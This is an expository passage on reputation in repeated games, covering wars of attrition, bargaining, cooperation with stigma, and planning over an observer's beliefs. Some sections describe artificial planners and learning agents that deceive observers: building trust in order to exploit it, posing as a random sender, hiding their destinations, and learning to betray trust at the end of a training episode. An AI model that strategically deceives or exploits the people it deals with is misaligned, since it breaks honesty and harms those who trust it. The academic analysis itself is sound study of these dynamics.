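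A weak chain keeps fighting only if the chance that the rival gives in makes up for the chain's losses. With 20 periods left, the rival's surrender is worth 30 to the chain, so the rival must give in at a rate of about one in 30 per period. The chain's surrender is worth 10 to the rival, and the chain must give in at a rate of about one in 20. As the fight goes on, both players' reputations for strength rise, because only weak players give in.

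One player may also give in at the start. If each has a 0.1 chance of being strong, the rival does so with probability 0.54. A weak chain then expects about 16 over the 20 periods, compared with 30 if it knew that the rival was weak. The chain therefore loses almost half its profit because of its doubt, while a weak rival expects 0 in either case.

Kreps and Wilson note that such a fight requires both sides to have a stake in their future reputation. If a different rival arrives each time and all rivals have the same payoffs, a weak first rival nearly always stays out, because looking strong would gain it nothing later.

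The same kind of fight can delay a bargain. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied two people dividing a sum of money, each of whom may be an obstinate type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Suppose both demand three quarters. Whoever gives in gets only a quarter, but the money is worth less the later they agree.

If both players discount the future at 10% a year, each gives in at a rate of 5% a year, which makes the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. When the players are equally likely to be obstinate, a strategic player can expect only a quarter of the bargain's value, which is what it would get by giving in immediately. Delay therefore destroys at least half the value, however small the chance that either player is obstinate.

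Modest demands can prevent much of this delay. Suppose one player demands three quarters and the other demands half, and each is thought to have a 1% chance of being obstinate. The modest player would get only a quarter by giving in, while the greedy player would get half, so the modest player loses less by waiting and needs a smaller chance of the other's surrender to keep holding out. The greedy player therefore gives in at a rate of 10% a year and the modest player at 20%, which makes the modest player's reputation for obstinacy grow twice as fast while both hold out.

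Both reputations must still reach certainty at the same moment. If one player's reached it first, the other player, if strategic, would give in at once, so the first player would have waited for that moment instead of conceding shortly before it. The greedy player makes up the difference by giving in at the start with probability 0.9. If both reputations started at one in 10,000, that probability would be 0.99. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate types become rare, provided each player can imitate a type that demands just under a certain share, which is one half when both players are equally patient.

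### One reputation in two disputes

The chain in Selten's story profits because every rival sees how it treated the others, but in bargaining the same visibility can hurt. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player who bargains with two others at once, such as a government with two groups of creditors. The government is either obstinate towards both groups or towards neither, and everyone sees any concession. Once the government gives in to one group, the other can hold out because it knows the government is strategic, so the government immediately gives in to both.

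Suppose each dispute is over a sum of 1 and everyone demands three quarters. The chance of being obstinate is 0.4 for the strong creditor, 0.2 for the government and 0.1 for the weak creditor. If the two disputes were separate, the government would expect 0.25 from the one with the strong creditor and 0.5 from the one with the weak creditor, because the weak creditor would give in at the start half the time.

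When the disputes are linked, the strong creditor waits at first. The government loses from delay in both disputes while only the weak creditor might give in, so it will keep holding out only if the weak creditor gives in twice as fast as usual. The weak creditor's reputation therefore grows twice as fast, and the weak creditor no longer needs to give in at the start. The government's expected total falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The strong creditor's payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, because the government used to give in to it immediately half the time and no longer does. The weak creditor still gets 0.25.

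If the dispute with the strong creditor is over twice as much money, the government gives in to both creditors at the start with probability 0.21, which raises the weak creditor's payoff to 0.35.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that the link changes payoffs only if an outer player starts with a higher reputation than everyone else. In that case the central player never gains from the link and sometimes loses, even if obstinate types are extremely rare. Real bargainers may be more stubborn than such models predict. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a 2015 laboratory test by Embrey and colleagues, in which people made more aggressive demands and held out longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts.

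### Do more honest people always help?

If the committed types are honest instead of tough, having more of them should presumably increase cooperation. Li and Lukyanov (2025) examined this in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, using a population where everyone interacts twice, first when young with an old partner and then when old with a young one. A young person who defects against a cooperator gets a stigma, which only their next partner sees.

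Honest people cooperate with partners whose records are clear and defect against those with a stigma. Strategic old people always defect because they have no future interactions. Strategic young people weigh the gain from defecting now against the value of a clear record later. Those who would lose less from being exploited are more willing to cooperate.

Suppose mutual cooperation yields 1 and exploiting a cooperator yields 3. If between one half and two thirds of people are honest, two outcomes are stable. Either all strategic young people cooperate with partners who have clear records, or none do. A third equilibrium, in which only some cooperate, is a tipping point between the two.

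When the share of honest people rises from 55% to 65%, the proportion of strategic young people who cooperate at the tipping point falls from 45% to 6%. The proportion of all young people, honest and strategic, who cooperate with such partners falls from 75% to 67%. The population will not stay at the tipping point, so these declines don't show that honesty reduces cooperation. If people expect slightly more cooperation than the tipping-point level, more of them choose to cooperate, until everyone does.

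A lower tipping point makes full cooperation easier to reach. In the stable outcome where strategic young people defect, having more honest people also increases cooperation, because only honest people cooperate. Once honest people make up more than two thirds of the population, that outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

Forgiveness is riskier in this model. When 60% of people are honest, full cooperation is impossible if more than one stigma in nine disappears before the next meeting. If every stigma disappears, all strategic people defect. Li and Lukyanov conclude that clearing records weakens people's incentive to cooperate, whatever they expect of others.

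### Compatible aims and the end of the game

Building a reputation by honouring trust or playing tit-for-tat leaves the other side better off than if no one could build a reputation, whereas building one by fighting entrants leaves it worse off. Two players who would both gain from an agreement can still end up in conflict if each wants to commit to a different one.

*Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) compares a game where reputation building brings cooperation with one where it brings conflict. In the first, both players get their best payoff of 1 from the same pair of actions. If one of them might be committed to its action in that pair, a patient player is guaranteed nearly 1. Thomas and Cripps found that reputation could fail in a similar game where both players moved at once. In Atakan and Ekmekci's game, one player sees the other's choice before moving, so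 punishing the other for cooperating would mean giving up an immediate payoff of 1 as well as its own reputation.

In the second game, the players can again coordinate, but one way gives the first player 2 and the second 1, and the other gives the first 1 and the second 2. If each player might be committed to the outcome it prefers, both hold out and get 0 in every period until one gives in. From then on the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, so even the loser would have done better by giving in at the start.

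How an interaction ends also matters. When everyone knows which round is last, imitation breaks down shortly before it, and the people who meet the planner then lose out. In Li and Lukyanov's model, strategic old people likewise always defect, but new young people keep arriving, so cooperation need not unravel across the whole population. A war of attrition may end much earlier than the game, but the losses grow as long as both sides hold out.

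Uncertainty about the length of the game can make cooperation possible even when there is no chance that any player is committed to cooperating. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. The same departure can also support almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, so it does not ensure cooperation.

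## Computing a reputation strategy as planning over beliefs

In the equilibrium models so far, observers know the planner's strategy and revise their beliefs accordingly. A planner that meets a particular observer may face a narrower problem. If it can predict how this observer forms beliefs and acts on them, it can treat the observer's belief as part of the situation and calculate which acts will bring the highest total reward.

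Let b be what the observer believes at the start of a round, and r(b) how the observer responds to the planner because of that belief. The planner's action a earns it a payoff of u against this response. The observer then sees a and revises the belief to b′. With n rounds left, the most the planner can earn is

V(n, b) = max over a of [ u(a, r(b)) + δ × V(n − 1, b′) ]

where δ is the discount factor. Reputation enters through the last term. To solve the equation, one finds the best action in the last round for every belief the observer might hold by then, and works back from there. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming. It resembles the backward induction of the chain-store story, except that only the planner does the reasoning.

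Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, divide the value of a planner's act into an immediate effect and a gradual one. The gradual effect depends on how much the act changes the observer's belief, how much the belief changes the observer's plans, and how much those plans change what the observer does. If any of these is zero, the planner gains nothing by building its reputation.

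An agent's objective can depend directly on what an observer believes about its type, such as its goal or its abilities. Miura and Zilberstein proposed a framework for this in 2021, which *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes. The agent usually predicts the observer's belief by assuming that the observer does inverse planning. A robot could use the method to choose movements that make its destination obvious early on. An objective can also reward false beliefs. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents with a bonus for misleading others about their role.

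### Five rounds of the trust game

Suppose the planner plays the trust game five times with the same observer and doesn't discount later payoffs. The planner's lead is the number of times it has honoured trust minus the number of times it has exploited it. The observer trusts whenever the lead is 0 or more, so the planner needs to keep track of only that number.

As before, a trusted planner gets 1 for honouring trust and 2 for exploiting it. A planner that isn't trusted gets 0 but can still improve its record. The table shows the most a planner can earn from each position.

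| Rounds left | Lead −1 | Lead 0 | Lead 1 | Lead 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

In the last round, a trusted planner exploits and gets 2. With two rounds left and a lead of 0, exploiting brings 2 now and a refusal in the next round, while honouring brings 1 now and 2 in the next round, so the planner honours. With a lead of 1, it can exploit in both rounds and get 4.

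When all five rounds remain, the lead is 0. Exploiting would bring 2 and leave a position worth 5, for a total of 7, while honouring would bring 1 and leave a position worth 7, for a total of 8. One way to earn the 8 is to honour twice and then exploit three times. The lead at the start of each round is then 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the observer trusts in every round.

A planner that always honoured would earn only 5. If it instead announced publicly that it would toss a fair coin in each round to decide whether to honour, the observer would expect the same payoff from trusting as from refusing, and the planner would expect 7.5 if the observer trusted. The observer gets 5 from the planner that always honours, expects 0 from the one that tosses a coin, and loses 1 to the one that earns 8.

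### When the observer sees it coming

The planner's 8 is the most it can earn against an observer who follows a fixed rule. An observer who could fill in the same table would refuse from the third round on, when the planner starts exploiting. The planner would then have no reason to honour in the first two rounds either. With a known last round and no doubt about the planner's type, both sides would end up with 0.

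Planning and equilibrium still differ when observers are unsure of the planner's type. The observers described earlier gave the planner a 0.01 chance of always honouring trust, and expected a strategic planner to honour with probability 0.4. They refuse for four rounds and start to trust after the fourth honoured act. In a ten-round game, a strategic planner does best against them by honouring nine times and exploiting in the last round, which earns it 7. This plan is best only because the observers are wrong about the planner, which honours nine times out of ten when they expected four.

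In equilibrium, the planner's behaviour has to match the frequency that observers expect. This is why the weak chain in Kreps and Wilson's model has to fight with probability exactly 1/3 in one town, whereas the planner in the five-round game never needs to randomise.

Observers may also learn from experience without foreseeing anything. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly travels to a destination it wants to hide, as a cash truck might. The observer sees the start of each journey, guesses the destination, and updates its method of guessing after learning the truth. In grid-world simulations, routes designed for an unchanging observer soon stopped working. An agent that revised its routes after each journey did better, but was always adapting to the observer's last improvement. The deception lasted longer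 when Cao and colleagues also trained the agent over many journeys to allow for how the observer would learn.

### What a tallying observer can lose

The observer in the five-round game uses empirical risk minimisation, a common rule in machine learning, and chooses whatever would have earned the most against the acts seen so far. Trusting would have earned the number of honoured acts minus the number of exploitations, and refusing would have earned 0. The rule is sensible if the planner's acts are random draws that do not respond to the observer.

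Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, asked how much a planner can gain from an observer whose behaviour depends only on such counts. They give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money. They compare the planner's earnings with the most it could earn by publicly committing to a fixed mixture of actions, and call any excess the deception bonus.

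In the five-round trust game, the bonus is 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, and it never gets larger in longer games. Each exploitation uses up one unit of lead that the planner has to gain by honouring, except for one final exploitation at a lead of 0. An observer who uses this rule therefore never loses more than 1 in total against a planner that maximises its own earnings. A planner could do more harm by exploiting whenever it is trusted and honouring whenever it is refused. Over five rounds, the observer would then lose 3, but the planner would earn only 6 instead of 8.

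The observer does much worse in other games. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples, both players choose between two options. The observer wins 1 from the planner if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, but may sit out for a tiny payment. A planner that commits to tossing a coin earns 0. If it alternates between the options instead, the observer bets on whichever option the planner has chosen more often, and sits out when the counts are equal. The planner wins every bet and earns 51 over 100 rounds.

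The planner may have to accept a lower payoff in some rounds to shape the count. In another example, one action always gives the planner a higher payoff than the other, whatever the observer does. Taking that action every time earns it 1 per round. If it instead takes the worse action every second round, it gets 0 in those rounds but leads the observer to respond in a way that lets it earn a large prize in the rounds between, so a prize of 10 would give it an average of 5. Some games offer no bonus, for example when one of the observer's actions is best whatever the planner does, because no belief will then change what the observer does.

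#### Finding the best sequence

A planner with two actions and 100 rounds has 2^100 possible action sequences. But an observer who only counts actions responds the same way to any two sequences with the same totals, so a program needs to store only the best result for each pair of totals. The table gives the time that Ahmadi and colleagues' programs need, up to a constant factor. A and B are the numbers of actions available to the planner and the observer, T is the number of rounds, and m is the number of rounds the observer remembers.

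| Observer remembers | Running time | What the planner is sure to get |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | A² × B × T^A | The best possible total |
| The last m rounds | A^(m+2) × B × T | The best possible total |
| The last m rounds, with m large | B × A³ × (m + 2A)^(2A) | At least half the best possible total |

If the observer remembers only the last m acts, the program must also store their order, because it has to know which act the observer will forget next. This becomes too slow when m is large. A faster method divides the game into blocks of m rounds. It uses one block to fill the observer's memory with the acts that will be most useful and the next to profit from them. If no payoff is negative, the best possible plan earns at least half its total in either the odd or the even blocks, so this method earns at least half of the best possible total.

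When the observer's memory is short and the game is long, the planner loses little by repeating one good cycle. In the trust game, suppose the observer remembers only the planner's last two acts and trusts if the planner honoured trust in at least one of them. The best cycle is to alternate between honouring and exploiting, which averages 1.5 per round. If the observer remembers only the last act, it refuses after every exploitation, and no cycle averages more than 1. The planner would earn more than this by announcing that it will toss a coin to decide whether to honour or exploit, if the observer believed the announcement.

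Cycles don't always help. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game with only five actions in which the planner earns nothing until it has taken four of them in exact proportions, which takes at least 12,900 rounds.

The problem becomes intractable when there are many actions. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that, against an observer who minimises empirical risk, finding a sequence of actions that earns even a fixed fraction of the best total, however small, is NP-hard. This holds even if one player's gain is always the other's loss. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof turns one of these puzzles into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. In the game, each of the planner's actions sets one variable, and the observer exposes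 itself to a huge loss only if the actions so far satisfy every condition. A program that could always find a good sequence would therefore solve the puzzle. This result is consistent with the exact programs, because their running time grows exponentially with the number of actions.

The planner may also not know which rule the observer follows. If it has a list of possible rules, it can try the best sequence of actions for each and gradually favour the sequences that earn more. Ahmadi and colleagues show that this earns at least half the best total, minus a loss from learning that matters less as the game gets longer. The guarantee requires an action that gives both players 0, which the planner can repeat to clear the observer's memory.

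#### Random games

Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical bonus by running 500 trials for each setting, with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1. The average bonus was consistently low in general-sum games and much larger in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It rose with the number of actions in zero-sum games, and grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both kinds. They suggest that the planner has less to gain by misleading the observer when both players can gain from the same outcome.

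The trust game, with its bonus of at most 0.5, fits this pattern. But random payoffs are a poor guide to the situations people and firms face. The observer in these experiments is also completely predictable, which probably explains part of the zero-sum bonus. An observer who tossed a coin in the matching game would lose nothing on average to a planner that alternates. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Mansour and colleagues, who identified learning rules that never let a planner earn more than it could by committing publicly to a strategy.

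### Posing as another type

In earlier work, the planner had the simpler task of choosing one false identity and keeping to it. The setting is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try to learn them from the follower's responses. The follower is the planner, because it can mislead the leader by responding as a different type would.

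In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas while a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is either type A or type B, depending on black-market prices, and the two types are equally likely.

| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
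| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the ranger knew that the poacher was type A, it should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher, and if the poacher attacks area 1, the ranger's expected payoff is 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should patrol each area half the time, which gives the ranger and the poacher 0 each. A type-A poacher that responds like type B faces the patrols meant for type B, and by attacking area 1 it earns an average of 1 instead of 0. The ranger then cannot tell the types apart and gets 0 against either.

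A ranger that foresees this can prevent it by patrolling area 1 very slightly more in its plan for type B, so that a real type-B poacher prefers area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff by 0.005 when the poacher is type B. A type-A poacher that wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2, where its expected payoff is −1/3, so it does better by behaving as type A. The ranger's average payoff rises from 0 to about 0.25. Like a kind act that requires a sacrifice, an attack on area 2 separates the types because it suits one of them better than the other.

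Gan and colleagues show that the leader's problem of finding such a policy is NP-hard in general, even to solve approximately. If followers could not imitate other types, the leader could quickly compute the best strategy for each type. The problem becomes tractable again if the leader may randomise over strategies for each reported type and uses only policies that give no follower a reason to pretend to be another type.

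The follower's side of the problem is easier. Gan and colleagues let the follower choose from a fixed list of types, but *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets it pretend to have any payoffs at all. The follower can compute its best pretence in polynomial time, so the computation grows only moderately with the size of the game. In the paper's example, a follower with a safe option worth 0.1 can expect only 0.1 from the leader's best strategy. If it behaves as though the safe option were worth 1, the leader cannot draw it away from that option, and may as well choose the strategy that gives the follower 1. The leader is indifferent in this example, but Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can generally find false payoffs that leave the leader only one best choice, at an arbitrarily small loss to itself.

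Later researchers applied the idea to security games with repeated attacks, and in 2023 Chen and colleagues studied how a follower can learn which false payoffs work best. Unlike the pool shark, such a follower never stops pretending, and it profits from how the leader treats the type it imitates.

Imitation can help the leader too. Gan and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and the follower acts as if it liked mutual cooperation. The leader can then commit to cooperation without expecting the follower to defect, and each player gets 1 more than if both had defected.

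### Planning when beliefs are hidden

The planners described so far could work out exactly what the observer believed, but usually a planner can only guess, because it does not know what the observer has noticed or how suspicious the observer was initially.

The standard model of planning with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a common example, an agent faces two doors. Opening one earns it 10 points, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses it 100. The agent can open a door or give up 1 point to listen, and what it hears is wrong 15% of the time. After one growl from the left, it puts the chance that the tiger is there at 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then lose it 6.5 points on average, so it listens again. After two growls from the same side, the probability is 0.97 and opening the other door would earn it 6.7 points on average.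 The agent listens only because it expects to act on a better belief later.

A POMDP represents other agents only as noise, such as a small chance that a door opens by itself, so the agent never learns what the others are like. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, to deal with this in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011; first appeared in a journal in 2005). Its hidden state, called the interactive state, combines the physical situation with a model of the other agent. The model may describe a simple habit, such as choosing at random, or a rational agent with its own preferences and beliefs.

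A planner's beliefs about an observer can include what the observer believes about the planner, what the observer thinks the planner believes, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the problem computable by cutting off this nesting at a chosen depth. An agent of depth 0 believes that others follow habits and do not think about anyone's mind, and an agent of depth 1 believes that others have depth 0. If the planner has depth 1 and the observer depth 0, the planner's reputation is the belief about the planner that it attributes to the observer. In this literature, an agent's type includes its current beliefs as well as its preferences, so an observer who changes its mind about the planner changes type.

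After each exchange, the planner considers every observer it might be facing. It estimates what that observer saw, how the observer would have revised its belief, and how likely the observer then was to respond as it did. Bayes' rule then gives the planner's new belief. The value of a belief is

U(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ × Σ Pr(o | a, b) × U(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the planner's expected immediate payoff, o is what the planner might observe next, and γ is the discount factor. The equation resembles the one for V, except that b is now the planner's own belief about the situation and the observer, including what the observer thinks of the planner. In the equation for V, b was the observer's belief, which the planner knew.

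*A Framework for Sequential Planning* also rules out changing another agent's mind directly. As *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains, actions can directly change only the physical state, so a planner can influence its reputation only through what the observer might notice.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi chose best responses over equilibria because a game can have many equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, as the folk theorem illustrates, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if it expects others to deviate. With an I-POMDP, an agent can compute a best response to any belief about the others, but that response may be poor if the belief is wrong. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open when such planners would reach an equilibrium with each other.

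The calculation also takes a lot of memory and time. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) notes that both grow exponentially with the number of agents, and that a good method from 2014 could handle five agents in total if the problem had no special structure to exploit. Planners therefore often use tree search. Starting from the current belief, a program branches on each action it might take and each response it might get, revises the beliefs along every branch, and averages the payoffs back to the start. Even a small game with 11 possible offers and two possible answers has about 13 quadrillion different histories after 12 rounds, so programs sample some of the branches instead of following them all.

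### Passing for a random player

Alon and colleagues used this method to simulate a game of that size, the repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 trials, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and otherwise both get nothing.

The receiver has depth 0 and thinks the sender must be one of three simple kinds. A random sender makes every offer with equal probability. The other two are threshold senders, which want to keep as much as they can but will raise a rejected offer. Each has a threshold, 0.1 or 0.5, which is the share it must keep for an agreement to be worth anything to it, and this limits how much it will offer. When the sender is one of these three kinds, the receiver can tell which from the first few offers. A threshold sender typically opens with an offer close to 0, and the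 receiver rejects its offers until they stop improving. A random sender doesn't respond to rejection, so the receiver accepts whatever it offers.

The planner in this game is a sender of depth 1 with one of the same two thresholds. It can simulate the receiver's beliefs and search through to the last trial. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver becomes nearly convinced that the sender is random. The planner then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender might make any offer, and punishing one seems pointless.

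On average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. A receiver who is sure the sender is random expects half the money. If that is the right baseline, the receiver got about 0.30 of each unit in the first case and 0.15 in the second, instead of 0.50. The receiver never changed its behaviour, and it believed throughout the game that the sender was random.

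The random sender serves as a commitment type here. Imitating it is useful because others cannot influence what a random sender does. A weak chain store benefits in the same way when it passes for strong, but its rivals consider that it may be pretending. The receiver, by contrast, assigns zero probability to a sender that plans, so more evidence cannot correct its mistake.

This limit applies at every depth, since an agent in such a model can represent only agents that reason less deeply than it does. In another study, Alon and colleagues found that buyers who reason more deeply than a seller pretend to be interested in something they don't want, so that the seller offers what they do want at a lower price.

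The size of the gap in the ultimatum game depends a lot on the game's design. Alon and colleagues gave the sender an exact model of the receiver, including how often it makes errors, and gave the receiver only three possibilities to consider. A sender unsure how the receiver would react to a sudden cut would have had to be more careful. The receiver could also do better without reasoning more deeply, for instance by checking whether its earnings match its model's predictions, as Alon and colleagues propose.

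## How far ahead an agent must look to invest in a reputation

The sender in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game could search through to the last trial before making its first offer. Most planners look less far ahead. Building a good reputation means giving up some reward now for more later, so a planner that stops looking too soon may see only the loss.

### The investment condition

Suppose observers currently trust the planner, and their trust is worth v to it in each period in which it honours. If it exploits them today it gains an extra g, but they then refuse to trust it for m periods. The planner has a discount factor of δ and looks d periods ahead. If it compares exploiting today with honouring throughout, it will honour only if

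g ≤ v × (δ + δ² + ... + δⁿ)

where n is the smaller of d and m. The planner ignores losses more than d periods away, and after m periods there are no more losses to count.

If g = 3, v = 1 and δ = 0.9, and observers have a long memory, a planner that looks three periods ahead expects a loss of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 from exploiting. This is less than 3, so it exploits. A planner with the same preferences that looks four periods ahead expects a loss of 3.10, so it honours. But if observers forgive after three periods, the loss never exceeds 2.44, and even a planner with unlimited foresight exploits.

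A less patient planner has to look further ahead, and below a discount factor of 0.75 no amount of looking is enough.

| Discount factor | Largest possible loss | Lookahead needed when g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4 periods |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7 periods |
| 0.76 | 3.17 | 11 periods |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | None is enough |

The condition leaves out the option of honouring today and exploiting later. In the example, a trusted planner gets 1 for honouring and 4 for exploiting. If it looks only one period ahead, exploiting now brings 4 and then nothing, while honouring now and exploiting next period brings 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. So it honours, planning to exploit next period, but then it faces the same choice and postpones again. If there is no last period and observers judge it only by its record, it can do this forever. Postponing beats exploiting now at any discount factor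 above 0.75, which is also the cutoff for a planner that looks ahead without limit.

How far ahead an agent must plan to invest in a reputation depends on what it expects to do with others' trust at the end of its planning horizon. If it expects to exploit that trust then, it needs to look only a very short way ahead.

### What people call myopia

People call an agent myopic for several reasons, which need different remedies. One is a low discount factor. At 0.7, the planner in the example may foresee every later refusal and still exploit because it gives them too little weight, in which case more computing time would not change its choice.

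Shallow search is a limit on calculation. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 doesn't honour when it searches three periods ahead, but it would if it searched four. It would also honour with three if it ended its search with a rough estimate of what a good record is worth from then on, as game-playing programs do for positions they can't search to the end. An estimate of 0.77 would be enough here.

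When an agent learns by trial and error, training may add up its rewards over only a short stretch of play, called an episode. If each episode has ten rounds and observers trust anyone with a clean record, the agent will learn to honour that trust for nine rounds and exploit it in the tenth. Observers might remember the betrayal and refuse to trust the agent in the next episode, but training doesn't count that loss against the betrayal. This can happen even if the agent values later rewards within an episode as much as immediate ones and plans all the way to the episode's end.

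Finally, the relationship may be about to end. If it survives each period with probability 0.7, even a planner that gives later payoffs full weight should act like one with a discount factor of 0.7 and exploit. It would have a reason to honour only if the relationship were more likely to continue or the temptation were smaller.

### When the relationship may end first

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee relies on the planner outlasting the observers' refusals, of which there are at most six in the trust game with a prior of 0.01. But a shop that nobody trusts may go bankrupt before it has shown what it is like. If each refusal has an even chance of ending the game, the planner survives six of them with probability 1/64. Even if it could then expect 100 periods of trust, the expected number at the start would be only about 1.6. A more patient planner discounts those later periods less, but the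 game is just as likely to end before they arrive.

Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games where both sides' actions affect the chance that play stops for good. The planner doesn't discount later payoffs, and observers see everything it does. A reputation can still be useless to the planner because it can't count on surviving long enough to benefit from it.

Luo finds two conditions that together restore the Stackelberg payoff. The chance of survival must be high enough for some equilibrium to sustain the Stackelberg action, which is similar to the investment condition. Observers must also respond only to what they believe about the planner's type, however they came to believe it. Economists call such equilibria Markov equilibria. Under both conditions there is only one Markov equilibrium, in which the strategic planner takes the Stackelberg action in every period,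 so observers can never distinguish it from the committed type.

A planner can build a reputation only if observers are unsure of its type. If they know it is strategic, their belief never changes, so observers who respond only to that belief can't punish a betrayal. Luo shows that Markov equilibria then cannot support the Stackelberg payoff, even when other equilibria can.

The result depends heavily on the restriction on observers. Without it, Luo constructs equilibria in which the strategic planner probably leaves the game in the first period and earns arbitrarily little. In a chain-store game where giving way to an entrant may end the chain's business, the chain may then get no more than the minimum its rivals can force on it. Luo calls these equilibria pathological because rivals vary their behaviour for reasons that don't affect their payoffs. That is a fair reason to find them unlikely,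 but the same sort of convention supported cooperation in the endless trust game with a known type. Anyone who excludes these equilibria should explain why observers would follow such conventions in the trust game but not here.

### People who know which round is last

In laboratory games, experimenters can fix when the game ends and see how far ahead people act. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had a borrower play eight periods. In each period, a lender could offer a loan, and the borrower could repay it or default. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters gave some of them payoffs that made repaying better. Lenders knew how common each type was but not which type they faced.

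In *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, Schmidt (1994) gives the payoffs, in an experimental currency, for the sessions in which 33% of borrowers preferred to repay.

| | Lender | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Borrower defaults | −100 | 150 |

An ordinary borrower gains an extra 90 by defaulting, and each later loan that it repays is worth 50 more to it than a refusal, so two later loans are enough to justify repaying now. A lender prefers to lend only if the probability of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 0.79.

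Kreps and Wilson's method predicts that an ordinary borrower will always repay the first three loans. As long as it has not defaulted and still gets loans, it should default on the fourth with probability 0.20 and on the next four with probabilities 0.35, 0.42, 0.56 and 1.

After many repetitions of the eight-period game, defaults became more frequent almost steadily as the end of each game approached. But ordinary borrowers repaid for longer and more often than they should have, and lenders occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted, which makes no sense if a default proves that the borrower is ordinary.

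Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment with a "homemade" prior. Lenders may have believed that 17% of borrowers with ordinary payoffs would act as if they preferred to repay. If another 33% of borrowers have payoffs that make them prefer to repay, the initial reputation is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.17 = 0.44 instead of 0.33, and the first default should come on the fifth loan instead of the fourth. A figure of about 17% also fitted sessions where only 10% of borrowers had those payoffs, and new sessions where none did.

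Schmidt points out that these consistent estimates came from only one period's data in each design, the first in which many borrowers defaulted. He fitted models with homemade priors, and models in which players expect occasional mistakes, to the data from all periods and from a later experiment. Some fitted well, but the sizes of the adjustments they needed were not consistent across experimental designs.

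Neral and Ochs (1992) ran the later experiment, reported in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. Their game had six periods, and each borrower faced the same lender throughout. They got similar results with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, then made defaulting less profitable for the borrower.

In equilibrium, this change makes lenders lend less and leaves borrowers' behaviour the same, although one might expect more lending and more repayment. Each side randomises to keep the other indifferent, as in the chain-store game, so borrowers' behaviour depends on lenders' payoffs, which haven't changed. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, a lender in the last period should lend with probability 90/140, or 0.64, to a borrower who has just repaid. If defaulting paid 100 instead of 150, a smaller reward would be enough to keep the borrower indifferent, and the probability would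 fall to 40/90, or 0.44.

Both predictions failed, and the response Neral and Ochs observed went in the opposite direction. Homemade priors can't explain these failures, because they change where randomising starts but not why players randomise. The prior implied by Neral and Ochs's data was also inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's estimate. People in these games seem to understand that a good record is worth more when more of the game remains. There is much less evidence that they keep each other exactly indifferent, as the model's precise numerical predictions require.

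#### Cooperation that moves back from the end

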